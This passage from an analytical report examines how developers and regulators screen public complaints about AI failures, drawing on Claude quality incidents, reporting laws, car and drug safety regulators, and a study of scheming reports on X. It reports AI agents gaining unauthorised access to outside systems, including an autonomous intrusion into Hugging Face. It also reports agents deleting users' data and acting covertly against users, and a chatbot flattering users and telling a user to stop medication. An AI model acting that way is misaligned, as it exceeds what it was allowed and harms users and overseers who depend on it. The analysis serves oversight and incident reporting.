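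Developers have only partly adopted these ideas. Longpre and Appel list Google among the organisations whose affiliates helped write the paper, but Google's bounty still excluded alignment issues that autumn. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty is closer to what Longpre and Appel wanted, because it pays for some failures that no security team would consider a vulnerability.

### Who notices first

Outsiders' reports matter more when developers' own monitors miss failures. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. People reported 38.3% of them, the figure Sidhu and colleagues cite, and automated monitors detected the rest. For Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%.

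Part of the reason is that many of the services were new, with 45.9% still in development or preview. Engineers had also adapted many of the monitors from other cloud services, where the monitors track measures such as response time, processor load and failed calls. A model can give wrong answers without affecting any of these measures. Chen and colleagues call this kind of failure invalid inference and found that users often identified it. It made up 14.5% of the high-severity incidents they studied in depth.

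Incidents reported by people were also less likely to be false alarms than those detected by monitors (6.6% against 11.0%), though in the other cloud services they were more likely to be (4.8% against 3.8%). But people's reports took longer to deal with. Engineers had to pass 14.3% of them from one team to another, compared with about 9% of the monitors' alerts, partly because an alert usually names the service that failed and often links to instructions for fixing it.

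These numbers are limited evidence about the public, because "people" includes Microsoft's own engineers, and Chen and colleagues do not separate them from customers. A complaint has probably also gone through some checking before it becomes an incident in the company's system, so 6.6% is not the error rate for forum posts.

An odd answer could come from a worn-out chip, a wrong setting, a bug in the code or a customer's mistake, and the answer alone usually doesn't show which. In the study, customers' incorrect use caused 14.1% of the high-severity incidents, so a screener who always assumed user error would have been wrong about six times in seven. However, some of those incidents were outages that nobody would have blamed on a user.

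### Claude in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, users began reporting that Claude's answers had worsened. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), staff found the first reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback. By late August the complaints had become so frequent and persistent that the company opened an investigation. Engineers found three separate bugs.

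The first problem began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Sonnet 4 started going to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature for very long documents. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads work across its servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", so if a person's first message went to a wrong server, the next one was likely to go there too.

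Some users therefore had serious problems while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other. Reports from satisfied users are weak evidence against a fault that affects few people, just as clean test runs are weak evidence against a rare failure. If a bug affects 1% of users, a hundred independent posts from people with no complaints would only reduce the odds that the bug exists to a little over a third of their earlier value, and a single good report of the fault could outweigh all hundred posts.

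The second bug, introduced on 25 August, corrupted Claude's output. Claude would put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or make obvious syntax errors in code. These symptoms were much more informative than "worse answers", because a Thai greeting in an English answer is hard to blame on a user's mood or a badly written prompt. On 2 September, engineers reversed the change that caused the bug.

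The third bug was the hardest to find. When Claude writes, it calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picks from the likely ones. A fault in the compiler, the software that turns code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens give completely wrong results. A workaround added in December 2024 for another problem had been masking the fault. Engineers removed it in late August, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug then appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated things, such as whether debugging tools were running, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

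Anthropic's quality tests did not show the decline that users were describing. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still score well on a benchmark after making one. Privacy rules also limit engineers' access to users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. Engineers might therefore learn from a forum complaint that something was wrong but have no conversation to examine. If the same user had clicked "thumbs down", they might have been able to read it.

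The company's staff knew online complaints were rising but had no clear way to match them to recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the jump with that day's server change. In this case the dates of the complaints were probably better evidence than their number, because popularity or a viral post could also have raised the number.

Old complaints became more useful once engineers understood a bug. Anthropic's engineers first saw the compiler fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on 4 September. Anthropic says they later noticed user reports about Opus 3 that matched the same bug, and they rolled back the change on that model on 12 September. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too as a precaution. This was reasonable because rolling back had little downside and the possible harm affected many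 people.

Anthropic began investigating about three weeks after the first complaints and gave a full explanation after about six. Its status page for the episode, *Model output quality* (2025), reported two bugs on 9 September and described both as resolved, while staff continued to investigate complaints about Opus 4.1. The post-mortem of 17 September added the corrupted output, which had affected Opus 4.1 in late August, and showed that the routing fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September. A complaint about Sonnet 4 on 10 September could therefore have been correct, even though the status page listed the problem as resolved.

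### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Seven months later, users again reported quality problems, this time with Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product built around the model.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "effort" setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium. On high, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort had seemed to reduce intelligence only slightly, and a message in the product explained the change. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most users kept the medium default. On 7 April, the company restored the higher default and called the original decision the wrong tradeoff.

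On 26 March, engineers introduced a change meant to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, so that resuming it would be cheaper and faster. A bug caused the deletion to repeat at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed several human and automated reviews. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They fixed it on 10 April.

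The last change, made on 16 April, was an instruction to keep the text between the agent's actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100, unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing the instructions one at a time, and one test showed that this instruction lowered performance by 3%. They removed it on 20 April.

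Anthropic says it began looking into the reports in early March, but that they were hard to tell from normal variation at first and that neither its tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the faults. To users, the response seemed less careful. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, writes that the company's early statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The company later said it had made changes for users' benefit and had listed them in its public changelog. It published the full post-mortem on 23 April, seven weeks after the first change. Both accounts may be true, since engineers can investigate a complaint while their colleagues dismiss it.

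Anthropic's staff had at least one good reason to doubt the complaints. They had immediately confirmed that the servers running the model, which had been at fault in 2025, were unaffected. But this ruled out only one explanation. The faults were in Claude Code itself, and many staff were using a different version from the public one. Anthropic later promised to have more staff use the public version.

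| Change | What users noticed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers, 2025 | Worse answers, severe for some and absent for others | 30 days to the first fix, 42 on all of Anthropic's own platform |
| Corrupted output, 2025 | Thai or Chinese characters, syntax errors | 8 days |
| Faulty choice of tokens, 2025 | Worse answers that came and went | About 9 to 17 days, depending on the model |
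| Lower default effort, 2026 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | 34 days |
| Deleted reasoning, 2026 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool | 15 days |
| Limits on length, 2026 | Worse code | 4 days |

The two problems that lasted longest came first in each episode, when the only symptom was a vague decline. The limits on length also produced a vague symptom, but by then engineers were already looking for faults and had widened their tests. The delay may therefore have depended as much on whether an investigation was open as on how clearly users described what they saw.

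Outside measurements didn't establish how bad the decline was. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 3%, because Kennedy's team counted defects, security problems and unfinished tasks in its own work, while the 3% came from one test of one instruction. Nolan also cites the security company Veracode, which found that the new Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. The older Opus 4.1 did so in 51%, so this is little evidence of a decline.

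### Hugging Face in July 2026

People who complain about quality usually can't see inside the system, but Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had much better information when it reported a breach of its own infrastructure. According to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had found and contained an autonomous AI agent there. OpenAI published its own account on 20 July, and the next day the two companies jointly attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model. On 27 July Hugging Face published a timeline of roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

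About five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and the joint attribution, while Claude's users waited weeks. Hugging Face had records of an intruder in its own systems, which would not be mistaken for ordinary variation in customer satisfaction. It could establish what had happened without knowing whose agent was responsible.

Few victims could have done as much as Hugging Face. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that it is an AI company that uses AI in its own defence, and that a similar intrusion elsewhere might have done more damage. Soon after the joint disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six, the earliest from April, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. A developer that relied on complaints might not have learned of such cases for a long time.

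### The symptom and the explanation

People who report a failure usually say what they saw and why they think it happened, often in the same sentence. "They've throttled Claude" combines an observation (the answers are worse) with a theory (the company is secretly saving computing power). The observation can be true even if the theory is false. Eighteenth-century witnesses who reported "thunderstones" likewise attached a false cause to something they had really seen.

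Anthropic denied the theory in both of its post-mortems, writing in 2025 that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load" and in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. Many users did not believe it. As Nolan explains, demand for Claude had grown very fast, and the company had introduced usage caps at peak hours and admitted that its infrastructure was stretched. OpenAI's revenue chief claimed in a memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough computing power, though OpenAI, as a rival, had an obvious interest in saying so.

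The theory that Anthropic lowered Claude's quality to manage demand was partly right. A change in how the company balanced load across its servers made the 2025 routing error much worse, so quality did depend on how it handled demand, even if nobody intended that. In 2026 Anthropic deliberately reduced how much Claude reasoned by default. It said the main reason was speed and that lower effort also made users' allowances last longer. Less reasoning also uses less computing power, so the company and its critics would expect much the same behaviour and disagree only about the motive. Users can notice the change in the answers but can't determine the motive from them.

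Some users also reported that Claude had become forgetful, while others reported that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes that both problems came from the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, because each deletion also forced the system to reprocess text that it would otherwise have kept in its cache. A screener who filed the first complaints under quality and the second under billing would have missed the useful fact that their dates coincided.

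Developers can also make the opposite mistake and reject a user's observation along with the user's theory about its cause. A developer that says "We never degrade our models" denies acting in bad faith but doesn't address the user's report that an agent lost track of its task. This may be part of why people told reporters that they felt "gaslit". Muratcan Koylan, an engineer at the company Sully.ai, complained that such responses made people question the quality of their own work. These users resembled the disbelieved witnesses Fricker describes, although a technical team may have disbelieved them more because it trusted its tests than because it was prejudiced against them.

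It would help to record what a user observed separately from the user's theory about the cause. Most of the fields in the flaw report that Longpre and Appel describe concern the observation, and the time of each failure would have been especially useful to engineers struggling to match complaints to changes. The theory is worth keeping as a suggestion about where to look. If a user insists that something changed on 4 March, an engineer can check what the company released that day without accepting the user's explanation.

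In 2026 Anthropic said that people who used the feedback command or posted "specific, reproducible examples online" had enabled it to find and fix the faults. Their examples were useful whether or not they also believed that throttling was occurring.

### Complaints without a post-mortem

Companies choose which failures to explain in public. Anthropic says it does not typically share so much technical detail and did so in 2025 because of the scope and complexity of the problems. Both of its post-mortems concern complaints that proved justified. A company has little reason to publish a long account of complaints it investigated and found to be mistaken, and it cannot write one about complaints it wrongly ignored, because it does not know which those are. Post-mortems therefore can't show how often developers dismiss true reports or how often users are wrong.

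The two post-mortems also don't give the number of complaints the company received each week. Without those numbers, outsiders can't judge the claim that the early reports looked like normal variation. For example, the claim would be hard to accept if complaints had doubled in the first week of August 2025, but easy to accept if they had risen by 1%.

Some of a company's statements about itself also deserve more trust than others. Anthropic has little reason to invent embarrassing admissions, such as that it removed a workaround too soon or chose the wrong default. Its denial of throttling serves its interests and rests on records that no outsider has examined. Both the admissions and the denial may be true, but readers have better evidence for the admissions.

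Microsoft's incident records are less selective because they include false alarms and minor faults as well as the failures that made news. But under company policy, Chen and colleagues could publish only percentages and normalised figures, not the actual numbers of incidents.

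## How regulators screen complaints from the public

New laws in the European Union, California and New York require AI companies to report certain failures. All three also give the public some way to contact the authorities. But a regulator that must deal with a company's report is often much freer to ignore one from a private person. Regulators of cars and medicines have handled public complaints for decades, and auditors and researchers have examined how well they do it.

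### Duties for companies, options for everyone else

Under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

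The office must also accept reports from the public. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially. Under the law, the office "shall review" reports from developers but "may review" those from the public. The law doesn't require staff to acknowledge a report from the public or explain why they set it aside. By contrast, when employees raise a concern through a large developer's internal channel, the company must give them monthly updates on its investigation.

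The law also requires the reporting form to include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. Almost anyone can give the date and a description, but to give the reasons, the reporter has to classify the incident before anyone has screened it. Outsiders will also seldom know what a company was doing internally. Rejecting incomplete forms would therefore exclude most reports from the public.

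Outsiders will have trouble finding out how the office uses its discretion. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and CalMatters (2025) notes that the law's transparency measures "stop short of full public visibility". The office must produce an anonymised summary every year, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. But the summary covers only incidents that the office has reviewed, so it need not mention or count reports from the public that staff never open.

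There is a reasonable case for saying that the office "may" review public reports instead of requiring it to. The legal definition is so narrow that most public reports will fall outside it, and a duty to review every complaint, such as one about a rude chatbot, would waste the time of staff responsible for watching for catastrophes. Even without investigating every report, the office could count those it sets aside and keep them in searchable form.

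New York's RAISE Act uses the same form and the same "shall" and "may". The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. A user's complaint could provide that information, so a developer that doesn't read its complaints may miss the deadline without noticing. Reports go to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The insurance publisher IRMI says the penalty can reach $3 million for repeat violations, but the Act gives private individuals no right to sue over violations.

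In Europe, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale. According to Sidhu and colleagues, providers have 2 days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days otherwise. The authority then has 7 days to take appropriate measures. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think the Act has been broken can complain to the same authority, which must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work. A person who can describe a harm but can't connect it to a breach of the Act may therefore struggle to use this channel. The original EU proposal made no provision for reports from the public, according to CSET's *Explainer for “An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting”*, which summarises a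 2024 review. The Brazilian and Canadian proposals also made none, while China's did.

In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because technical standards and national authorities were late, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amended *Article 113* postpones only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, so it doesn't postpone the reporting duty in Article 73, which is in Chapter IX. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that obligations the amendments don't address keep their original dates. The reporting duty has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it has little to apply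 to in practice because the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

| Law | Who must report, and by when | Can the public report? | What must the authority do with a public report? | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems: 2, 10 or 15 days | Not under Article 73, but Article 85 allows complaints about breaches | Take it into account | 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules follow in 2027 and 2028 |
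| California SB 53 | Frontier developers: 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Yes | Nothing; it "may review" it | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers: 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | Yes | Nothing; it "may review" it | 1 January 2027 |

According to the National Law Review, the EU did not postpone the separate duties, including reporting, for general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office will supervise some systems directly and receive serious-incident reports about them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

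A European who wants to complain may first have trouble finding the right office. By July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified the Commission of their contact points, and three other countries had done so provisionally. The Commission had also not yet published its final guidance on Article 73. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists that guidance among the Commission's plans for 2026 and describes it as covering reporting by providers.

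### Chatbot complaints at the Federal Trade Commission

Americans who believe a chatbot has harmed them can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices. Complaints go into Consumer Sentinel, a database that the FTC shares with other law-enforcement agencies. The database received about 6.5 million reports in 2024. The FTC describes these reports as unverified. It says that it can't resolve individual cases but uses reports to find patterns and build investigations.

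WIRED magazine used a public records request to obtain about 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT that the FTC had received by August 2025. In *People Who Say They're Experiencing AI Psychosis Beg the FTC for Help*, Haskins (2025) describes most of them as ordinary, for example from people who couldn't cancel a subscription or disliked an essay the chatbot had written. But several alleged serious psychological harm, and TechCrunch counted at least seven that described delusions, paranoia or emotional crises. In March 2025 a mother in Utah reported that her son was having a delusional breakdown. She said ChatGPT was advising him not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous.

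Ranking these complaints by number would put billing first. The seven about mental health crises make up 3.5% of the 200, and a negligible share of all the complaints in Consumer Sentinel. The count is also a poor measure of how common such crises are. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people a week. Many of them would have been ill anyway, and OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure. Still, the estimate suggests that very few people who have a mental health crisis while using a chatbot complain to the FTC about it.

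The dates of these complaints could help an investigator more than their number, as with the complaints about Claude in 2025. Ezell and colleagues recount that on 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model overly flattering, and that the company could only hypothesize why. A cluster of complaints in the following days about a chatbot endorsing delusions would have been worth comparing with the update. The Utah mother complained in March, before the update, so it can't explain her complaint.

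The FTC has disclosed little about what it did with these complaints. The records include the consumers' reports but omit what staff decided about them. FTC investigations are usually confidential, so outsiders can't tell a complaint that staff dismissed from one that is part of an open case. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The agency did not link the inquiry to particular complaints, and the inquiry's focus on minors leaves out the adults who had complained.

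### One screener and 330 complaints a day

*Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns*, a 2015 audit report by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, describes how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) screened complaints about cars. The office responsible received about 330 complaints a day. One employee read them all and decided, often within seconds, which might concern safety. That person set aside about 90% and passed the rest to eight specialised screeners, who also monitored other sources.

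Even a screener who did nothing else for eight hours would have had less than 90 seconds per complaint. Decisions made that quickly could still have been sound, because many complaints to a car regulator have nothing to do with safety, and an experienced reader can recognise those at once. The more serious finding was that the office had no process for reviewing the first screener's decisions, so it couldn't know how many real defects were among the complaints set aside.

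Checking the screener's decisions would have taken little work. The screener set aside about 297 complaints a day. If 1% of those decisions were wrong, a second person who carefully reread one day's rejections would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. An office that did this every few months would at least learn whether it had a problem.

The inspector general also examined how NHTSA had missed a defect in General Motors cars. The ignition switch in models such as the Chevrolet Cobalt and Saturn Ion could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine would then stall, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. Since 2003, NHTSA had received 9,266 complaints about the recalled vehicles, of which 72 reported injuries and three reported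 deaths. These complaints covered every kind of fault, so the pattern was harder to see than the total implies, but some drivers had described the switch problem quite clearly.

Complaints that got past the one overworked screener could still be rejected at a second screening. In 2007 the chief of NHTSA's screening division proposed investigating airbags that had failed to inflate in Cobalts and Ions, citing 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 reports from GM's field staff. A panel turned the proposal down because it saw no trend that justified an investigation.

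The panel had no explanation for how the ignition switch could disable the airbags. NHTSA had a Wisconsin state trooper's report that linked the switch's position to the airbags' failure in a fatal 2006 crash, but the two employees who reviewed it missed the connection. As with reports of fallen stones, readers gave little weight to reports that two events had happened together when they couldn't see how the events were related.

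GM's duty to report defects had not solved the problem either. US law gave carmakers five working days to notify NHTSA once they knew of a safety defect. Some GM employees had known about the switch for years, and in 2014 the company paid a $35 million penalty for reporting it late. A regulator that relies on companies' reports will know least about the failures that companies conceal, which is where complaints from the public are most valuable. California and New York therefore have good reason to look at more of the public's reports than their laws require.

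NHTSA accepted all 17 of the inspector general's recommendations, which included better quality control and training for screeners. It has since reorganised its defects office and modernised its data systems. But a second audit, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process for Safety Defect Analysis* (2023), found that the office still missed its own investigation deadlines and did not consistently document its work.

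### How medicines regulators keep doubtful reports

Modern drug safety reporting grew out of a disaster that doctors first described informally. In December 1961 *The Lancet* published a short letter from William McBride, an Australian obstetrician. He had noticed severe limb defects in babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, and he asked whether other readers had seen the same. The United Kingdom set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964 so that doctors could report such observations, and patients can now use it too.

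The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which runs the Yellow Card scheme, asks people to report suspicions without requiring proof. A usable report needs a patient, a suspected medicine, a suspected reaction and someone who can be contacted. The reporter doesn't have to explain how the medicine caused the reaction or show that the reaction meets a legal definition. Californians who report an AI incident have to give reasons that Yellow Card reporters can leave to the assessors.

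Assessors can then grade how likely it is that the medicine caused the reaction. Many use a system from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which maintains the WHO's global database of suspected reactions. *The use of the WHO-UMC system for standardised case causality assessment* defines six categories.

| Category | What the assessor knows |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, no disease or other drug explains the event, and it responded plausibly when the patient stopped the drug. The event is also a recognisable effect of the drug, and restarting the drug brought it back if that test was needed |
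| Probable | The timing fits, other explanations are unlikely, and the patient improved after stopping |
| Possible | The timing fits, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a connection improbable, and other explanations are plausible |
| Conditional | The assessor needs more data, or is already examining it |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it or verify it |

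The last two categories let an assessor record a lack of information without treating it as evidence against the report. An assessor marks a report "unlikely" when they doubt that the drug caused the reaction, and "unassessable" when the file doesn't allow a judgement. An office that has only "accept" and "reject" records both kinds of report the same way, so nobody can later separate the ones it had grounds to doubt from the ones it couldn't judge.

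The Utah mother's complaint shows how this could work for a chatbot. Her son became ill while he was using ChatGPT, so the timing may fit. But he had been prescribed medication, perhaps for an illness that could explain the breakdown on its own. An assessor might grade the complaint "possible" as it stands. If the family still had the conversations and was willing to share them, "conditional" would be better, because the logs would show what ChatGPT had told him. If he had deleted them and nobody could recover a copy, the claim that ChatGPT told him to stop his medication might be "unassessable". In each case the complaint would stay on file.

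The Uppsala centre warns that these grades can't prove a connection or turn uncertainty into certainty. Two assessors may also disagree about whether another explanation is "plausible", much as database editors can disagree about the but-for test.

Reporting to these schemes is also very incomplete. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported, which would mean about 17 reactions for every report. One reason is that doctors don't report a reaction when they don't suspect the drug, even if the scheme accepts mere suspicions. The heart drug practolol damaged some patients' eyes, but doctors rarely suspected it when a patient complained of dry eyes, and the Yellow Card scheme received almost no reports of the problem. After an eye specialist described the syndrome in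 the 1970s, doctors sent in a couple of hundred cases that they had already seen.

### When weak reports become a signal

Medicines regulators call a possible new connection between a drug and a reaction a "signal". A signal usually requires more than one report, though fewer are needed when the reaction is serious and the reports are good. Regulators seldom know how many people had the reaction without reporting it, so they can't calculate its true rate. Instead, they check whether the reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug, which statisticians call disproportionality.

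Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) describe a simple version in *Use of Proportional Reporting Ratios (PRRs) for Signal Generation from Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reports*. The proportional reporting ratio is:

PRR = (share of the drug's reports that mention the reaction) / (share of all other drugs' reports that mention it)

They treated a combination of a drug and a reaction as a signal if it had at least three reports, a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated.

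The same calculation works for AI agents. Suppose a regulator holds 100 reports about agent A and 5,000 about other agents.

| | Agent ignored an instruction to stop | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| All other agents | 40 | 4,960 | 5,000 |

The failure makes up 4% of the reports about agent A and 0.8% of the reports about other agents, so the PRR is 5. If agent A were like them, the regulator would expect about one such report instead of four. Chi-squared, with the usual correction for small numbers, is about 8.3. The four reports therefore meet all three conditions, even if each was too weak to justify an investigation on its own.

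A signal is a reason to investigate and doesn't show that the product caused the failure. Evans and colleagues applied their method to 15 newly marketed drugs in the Yellow Card database and found 481 signals. About 70% were reactions that doctors already recognised, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying disease, and 17% needed further evaluation. The high share of known reactions shows that the method finds real effects, but it also means that most signals gave regulators no new information.

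The ratio is also easy to distort. If one of the four reports about agent A went viral and 20 people submitted copies of it, the PRR would rise to 25 without any new evidence. If a price rise led to 400 complaints about agent A's billing, the four reports would fall to 0.8% of all complaints about the agent, the PRR would drop to 1 and the signal would disappear. An analyst can correct for both by removing duplicates and excluding billing complaints, but must first notice the distortion.

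### What carries over to AI

The least technical features are the easiest to copy. An AI regulator could accept reports based on suspicion, keep reports it can't yet judge, and reread a sample of the reports it set aside. It could do all this without deciding what counts as an AI incident or having access to a company's logs.

Disproportionality is harder to copy because it depends on a shared vocabulary. Medicines regulators code reactions with a standard medical dictionary, so "threw up" and "vomiting" count as the same reaction. Users of AI agents have no such dictionary. If two of the four people in the example wrote that agent A "forgot" their instruction, and two that it "went rogue", a clerk might file them under separate headings, and neither heading would have the three reports needed for a signal. The office can start with an incomplete dictionary if it keeps the original wording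 and can recode old reports later.

Regulators of cars and medicines can also estimate how many people were exposed, using vehicle registrations and sales or prescription figures. A signal can then lead to a proper study of how often the failure occurs. AI developers know how many people use each product, but outsiders usually see only the figures that companies choose to publish, such as OpenAI's 0.07%. Ten reports about an agent with a thousand users suggest a much more common failure than ten about an agent with a hundred million. The office could not distinguish between these cases using the four facts on the Californian and New York forms.

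A developer can also change an AI product overnight and keep its name, whereas a drug stays much the same from month to month. In the GM case, the company quietly improved the ignition switch in 2006 but kept its part number, so investigators who later compared older and newer cars thought the parts were identical. Similarly, people who complained about Claude Code in spring 2026 were using a product whose default settings had changed under the same name. This is another reason to record the exact time of each failure.

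AI failures are in one respect easier to investigate than drug reactions. To find out whether a drug caused a reaction, a doctor may have to stop the treatment and sometimes restart it at some risk to the patient. An AI developer can switch back to an earlier version and see whether the complaints stop, as Anthropic did in 2025, or run both versions on test data. This works for a bug in an agent but not for a person's delusions, because they may continue long after the chatbot has changed.

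Medicine also has doctors and pharmacists who see many patients, keep records and know where to send a report. Even so, CSET's explainer found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. Most people who see an AI system fail have no such professional to consult. Sidhu and colleagues note that there has been little work on supporting voluntary reports from the public, such as how someone without technical knowledge could write a description of a failure that others can use.

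## What measurements of screening show

Regulators of cars and medicines can count the complaints they receive, but many people who see an AI agent misbehave post about it on social media, where no office counts the reports. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London screened millions of these posts and published how many were left after each step. The UK's AI Security Institute funded the project.

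They were looking for scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that differ from those of its users or developers. Few posts show all of that, so they also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which has to be at least one of misaligned or covert. A single action against the user's wishes is enough, so Summer Yue's email agent qualifies even though it admitted what it had done.

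### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The researchers searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model rated each post's relevance as none, low, medium or high. They told it that missing a relevant post was far worse than including a borderline one. They then had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, score the remaining posts from 0 to 9 and told it to assume a mundane error when in doubt. They kept the posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event.

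| Step | What remained | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 3,391,950 posts | |
| Pre-screening by the cheap model | 183,420 posts | 5.4% |
| Score of at least 5 out of 9 | 895 posts | 0.5% |
| Merging of duplicates | 698 incidents | 78% |

It makes sense to be lenient early and strict later, because an unnecessary second reading takes little effort, while a post dropped early never gets one. But the pre-screening may have been less lenient than the instructions suggest. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe the posts that passed using the wording of the "high" rating, so they seem to have dropped those rated "medium". The "medium" rating was for specific, worrying behaviour with limited evidence or context, which fairly describes most informal reports.

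The keyword search also excluded some reports before any model read them. It left out posts that described a failure without a screenshot or link. The published list of search terms includes "ignore" but not "forget", so the search could also have missed a post saying that an agent "forgot" an instruction, unless another word in the post matched.

Merging duplicates reduced 112 of the 895 posts, all about Yue's inbox, to one incident. Software grouped posts with similar wording, then combined groups that involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. The researchers checked every group of three or more posts and separated six different users' accounts of Claude deleting data, which the software had combined. They also split five posts about the coding tool Replit and other agents into five incidents, although they describe one as "a later report" of a database deletion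 and another as a follow-up on a wiped codebase. They seem to have counted two events twice, which hardly changes the total.

### What the scores mean

| Score | What the post contains | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Nothing relevant, or a clear case of error, misuse or misunderstanding | Not counted |
| 2 | A claim without a transcript, screenshot or link | Not counted |
| 3 | Some evidence, but an innocent explanation is at least as plausible | Not counted |
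| 4 | Evidence of unusual behaviour, but with gaps or other plausible explanations | Not counted |
| 5 | Clear evidence that makes an innocent explanation less plausible, but it is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are doubts about credibility | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
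| 8 | The same, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

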